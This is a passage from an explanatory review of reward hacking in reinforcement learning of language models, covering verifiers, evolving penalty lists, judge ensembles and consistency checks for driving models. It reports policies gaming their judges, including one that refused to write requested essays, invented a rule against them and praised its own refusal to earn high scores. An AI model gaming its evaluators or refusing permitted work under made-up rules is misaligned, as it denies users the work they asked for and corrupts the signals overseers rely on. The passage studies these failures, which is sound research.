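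Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes a proof and assesses it. The proof's score makes up 76 percent of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24 percent. A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults, but nothing if the model claims full marks. Unlike an ordinary consistency reward, this one compares the self-assessment with an outside verdict.

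A wrong proof can still earn the full reward if the verifier misses the mistake and the model also rates its own proof as correct. Meta-verification catches faults that the verifier invents, but it has nothing to check when the verifier reports none. Shao and colleagues therefore labelled new proofs by running the verifier several times and assigning the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. If each analysis has a 30 percent chance of catching a mistake, eight independent analyses will all miss it about 6 percent of the time. But their errors may not be independent, as with the olympiad proof that a judge overscored in all 16 attempts.

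In human grading, the final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, though it used a very large amount of computation to search for and check proofs. These results support the system as a whole, but they don't show how much meta-verification contributed, because *DeepSeekMath-V2* includes no proof generator trained without it.

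### Retraining the judge during training

Judges such as Master-RM and Pinocchio are trained once on known mistakes and stay the same while the policy changes. Shao and colleagues instead alternated between training the verifier and the proof writer, using the writer's new proofs as training data for the verifier. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts.

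Retraining a reward model once on examples of exploits is less reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing against reward models that predict human preferences. About 60 percent of the counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The researchers then added about 15,000 examples of the counselling policy's exploits to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train its reward model. A new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly in different ways. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test data, which went from 78.5 to 78.6 percent.

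Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and updates a list of penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and may add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller judge checks every response against the list, and each match lowers the response's score by 0.5 points.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Writing, best | Writing, late |
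|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The scores come from outside benchmarks. "Late" means the average over steps 150 to 200 of a 200-step run. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the main counselling results, which could have favoured Dynalize. But Dynalize kept its advantage when Kimi K3 graded the same comparison, with late scores of 4.05 against 3.59.

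Dynalize reacts only after a habit has appeared in several responses, and it adds a judge call for every response. It also finds style exploits more easily than errors of fact. If a driving trace states the wrong manoeuvre and the path matches it, the text alone contains no suspicious pattern. A penalty writer would need the camera image or the reference path to notice the mistake.

### KL penalties, early stopping and several judges

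A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model can slow exploitation, but it penalizes good changes as well as bad ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies from three different models against judges that scored responses without reasoning first. A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, supplied these judges' training data and evaluated the policies. All the policies ended up exploiting their judges, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, generally delayed the exploitation and let policies reach a higher peak score from gpt-oss-120b.

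Early stopping can preserve that peak if the developer can reliably tell when quality starts to fall. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, stopping at the best point would have kept the score at 3.69 instead of 3.39. But Dynalize still scored 3.84 late in training, so stopping early would have missed some possible improvement. Early stopping also can't help when the score is false from the start, as in Wang's experiments, where accuracy never clearly rose.

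Using several judges prevents only the exploits that at least one of them detects. Suppose each of three judges accepts an empty phrase on 60 percent of problems, and the policy is rewarded only when all three accept. If their mistakes are independent, the phrase passes on about 22 percent of problems. If they all fail on the same problems, it still passes on 60 percent, despite three times as many judge calls. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared systematic errors.

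None of these measures specifically addresses a wrong but consistent decision. A KL penalty can preserve a mistake the policy learned during SFT, and several judges can all accept that mistake if they only compare the trace with the path.

### Grading results with a different instrument

A developer needs a final test that the policy hasn't learned to satisfy. Liu and colleagues show that switching to another LLM judge may not be enough. When they trained policies against judges that reasoned before scoring, the ratings from a different judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising. The researchers found out why by reading the outputs of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for an essay about good habits, it refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and then praised its own refusal. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

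The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, the policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs there, while gpt-oss-120b scored them one at a time in the original experiment, so the weakness wasn't tied to one model or one method of scoring. Adding rules against this behaviour to the prompt for gpt-oss-120b didn't stop the trick from working.

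For mathematics, a better final test is to check answers against an answer key or have an expert check them. For driving, it is to measure an outcome, such as collisions in a simulator that the policy didn't train on. These tests can catch a wrong but consistent answer because they don't depend on the policy's explanation. They take more effort than adding another judge, but reading a small random sample of outputs takes little and was enough to expose the refusals.

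The final test is no longer independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose between training runs. They are then selecting policies for that score too, though much less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

### Making the stated decision constrain the planner

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, make the planner depend on the stated decision instead of rewarding agreement afterwards. Their driving model works like this:

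1. Its perception system reports facts about the scene, such as a red light for the car's lane. Software then rules out decisions that those facts forbid, such as accelerating.
2. The language model chooses to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. It also gives a target, such as slowing to 4 metres per second.
3. A small module turns the decision and target into a numerical code, using the car's current speed but nothing from the language model's internal state.
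4. The planner uses this code and its own information about the scene to produce a path.

The planner could still learn to ignore the code. Recorded driving contains only one decision per scene, so it can often infer the right path from the images alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated alternative versions of each recorded path, where the car stops, slows down, keeps its speed or accelerates. They removed versions that would cause a collision or break certain traffic rules. The planner then had to produce different paths for the same scene, and only the decision indicated which one was right.

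When the researchers forced the model to make a different decision, its planned path followed that decision at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive, the model it builds on. When trained without the alternative paths, the new planner followed every forced decision in only 32 percent of scenes. On ten simulated routes, the full model's stated decision and planned path disagreed 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for MindDrive.

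During reinforcement learning, this design keeps the planner frozen and changes only the choice of decision, with a reward based on how the simulated drive goes. The policy therefore has to choose better decisions to earn more reward, and it cannot rewrite a decision to describe a path it has already chosen. But the constraint on the planner covers only speed, and because it is learned, the planner can still violate it.

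A wrong but consistent decision also passes the consistency check, and the planner carries it out. The planned paths collided 0.50 percent of the time with decisions taken from the human driver's recorded path, and 1.31 percent of the time with decisions from an earlier version of the model's own language component. The more closely a planner follows decisions, the more it depends on them being right. The planner trained without alternative paths followed decisions less closely, and its collision rate with the same language component was slightly lower, at 1.16 percent. That comparison rests on a single training run of this planner, so the difference may be noise.

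Ruling out forbidden decisions, such as driving through a red light, helps with some mistakes, but only if the perception system detects the light. A separate safety rule can also replace the model's decision. When Zhang and colleagues added rules for red lights and imminent collisions, the planner carried out the rule's decision on 7,372 of 7,375 steps. The rules didn't improve driving, and the overall score on the ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6.

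The driving gains are modest. The model scored 78.5 out of 100 on the full benchmark. MindDrive scored 78.0 according to its developers, and 73.2 when Zhang and colleagues tested it on their own hardware. The car's movement differed from the stated speed decision 52 percent of the time, because the model makes a new plan at every step. The stated decision therefore describes the current plan much more reliably than it predicts what the car will do over the next few seconds.

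### Checking consistency while the car drives

A consistency check can also run after training, when the policy can no longer adapt to it. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu et al.) tested whether such a check could flag unsafe plans from Alpamayo 1.5. The best version of the check gives a judge the path's position relative to the lane.

The check depends on the trace correctly describing what the car should do, and traces are often wrong. People judged 50 of 150 traces unreliable, and 43 of those contained claims that the scene didn't support. If someone is standing in the road but the trace describes it as clear, a plan to drive on still passes the check.

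Among the 100 plans with reliable traces, nine were unsafe. Seven of the nine contradicted their traces, and the lane-aware check flagged all seven with each of the four judges. The other two were consistent with their traces, as were five of the 15 unsafe plans in a separate set from hazardous scenes. The check also raised many false alarms. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 18 of the 91 safe plans, mostly because they differed from their traces in harmless ways.

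Speed is another problem, since Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took a median of 3.75 seconds per check, so it could examine only about one plan in 38. A model that outputs a verdict without writing any text took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of 74 consistent plans. Requiring two alarms in a row can reduce such errors. With a small Qwen judge, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 percent but lowered the share of inconsistencies caught from 88 to 60 percent.

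*Commit2Drive*'s restricted decisions would make this kind of check much easier because a fixed rule, rather than an LLM, can compare them with the path. Either check would still need a separate test of whether the decision suits the road. Yu and colleagues tested only recorded plans, so it isn't known whether braking or replanning after an alarm would make the car safer. If a developer used the check as a training reward, the policy could learn to pass it, which would make a lack of alarms less reassuring.
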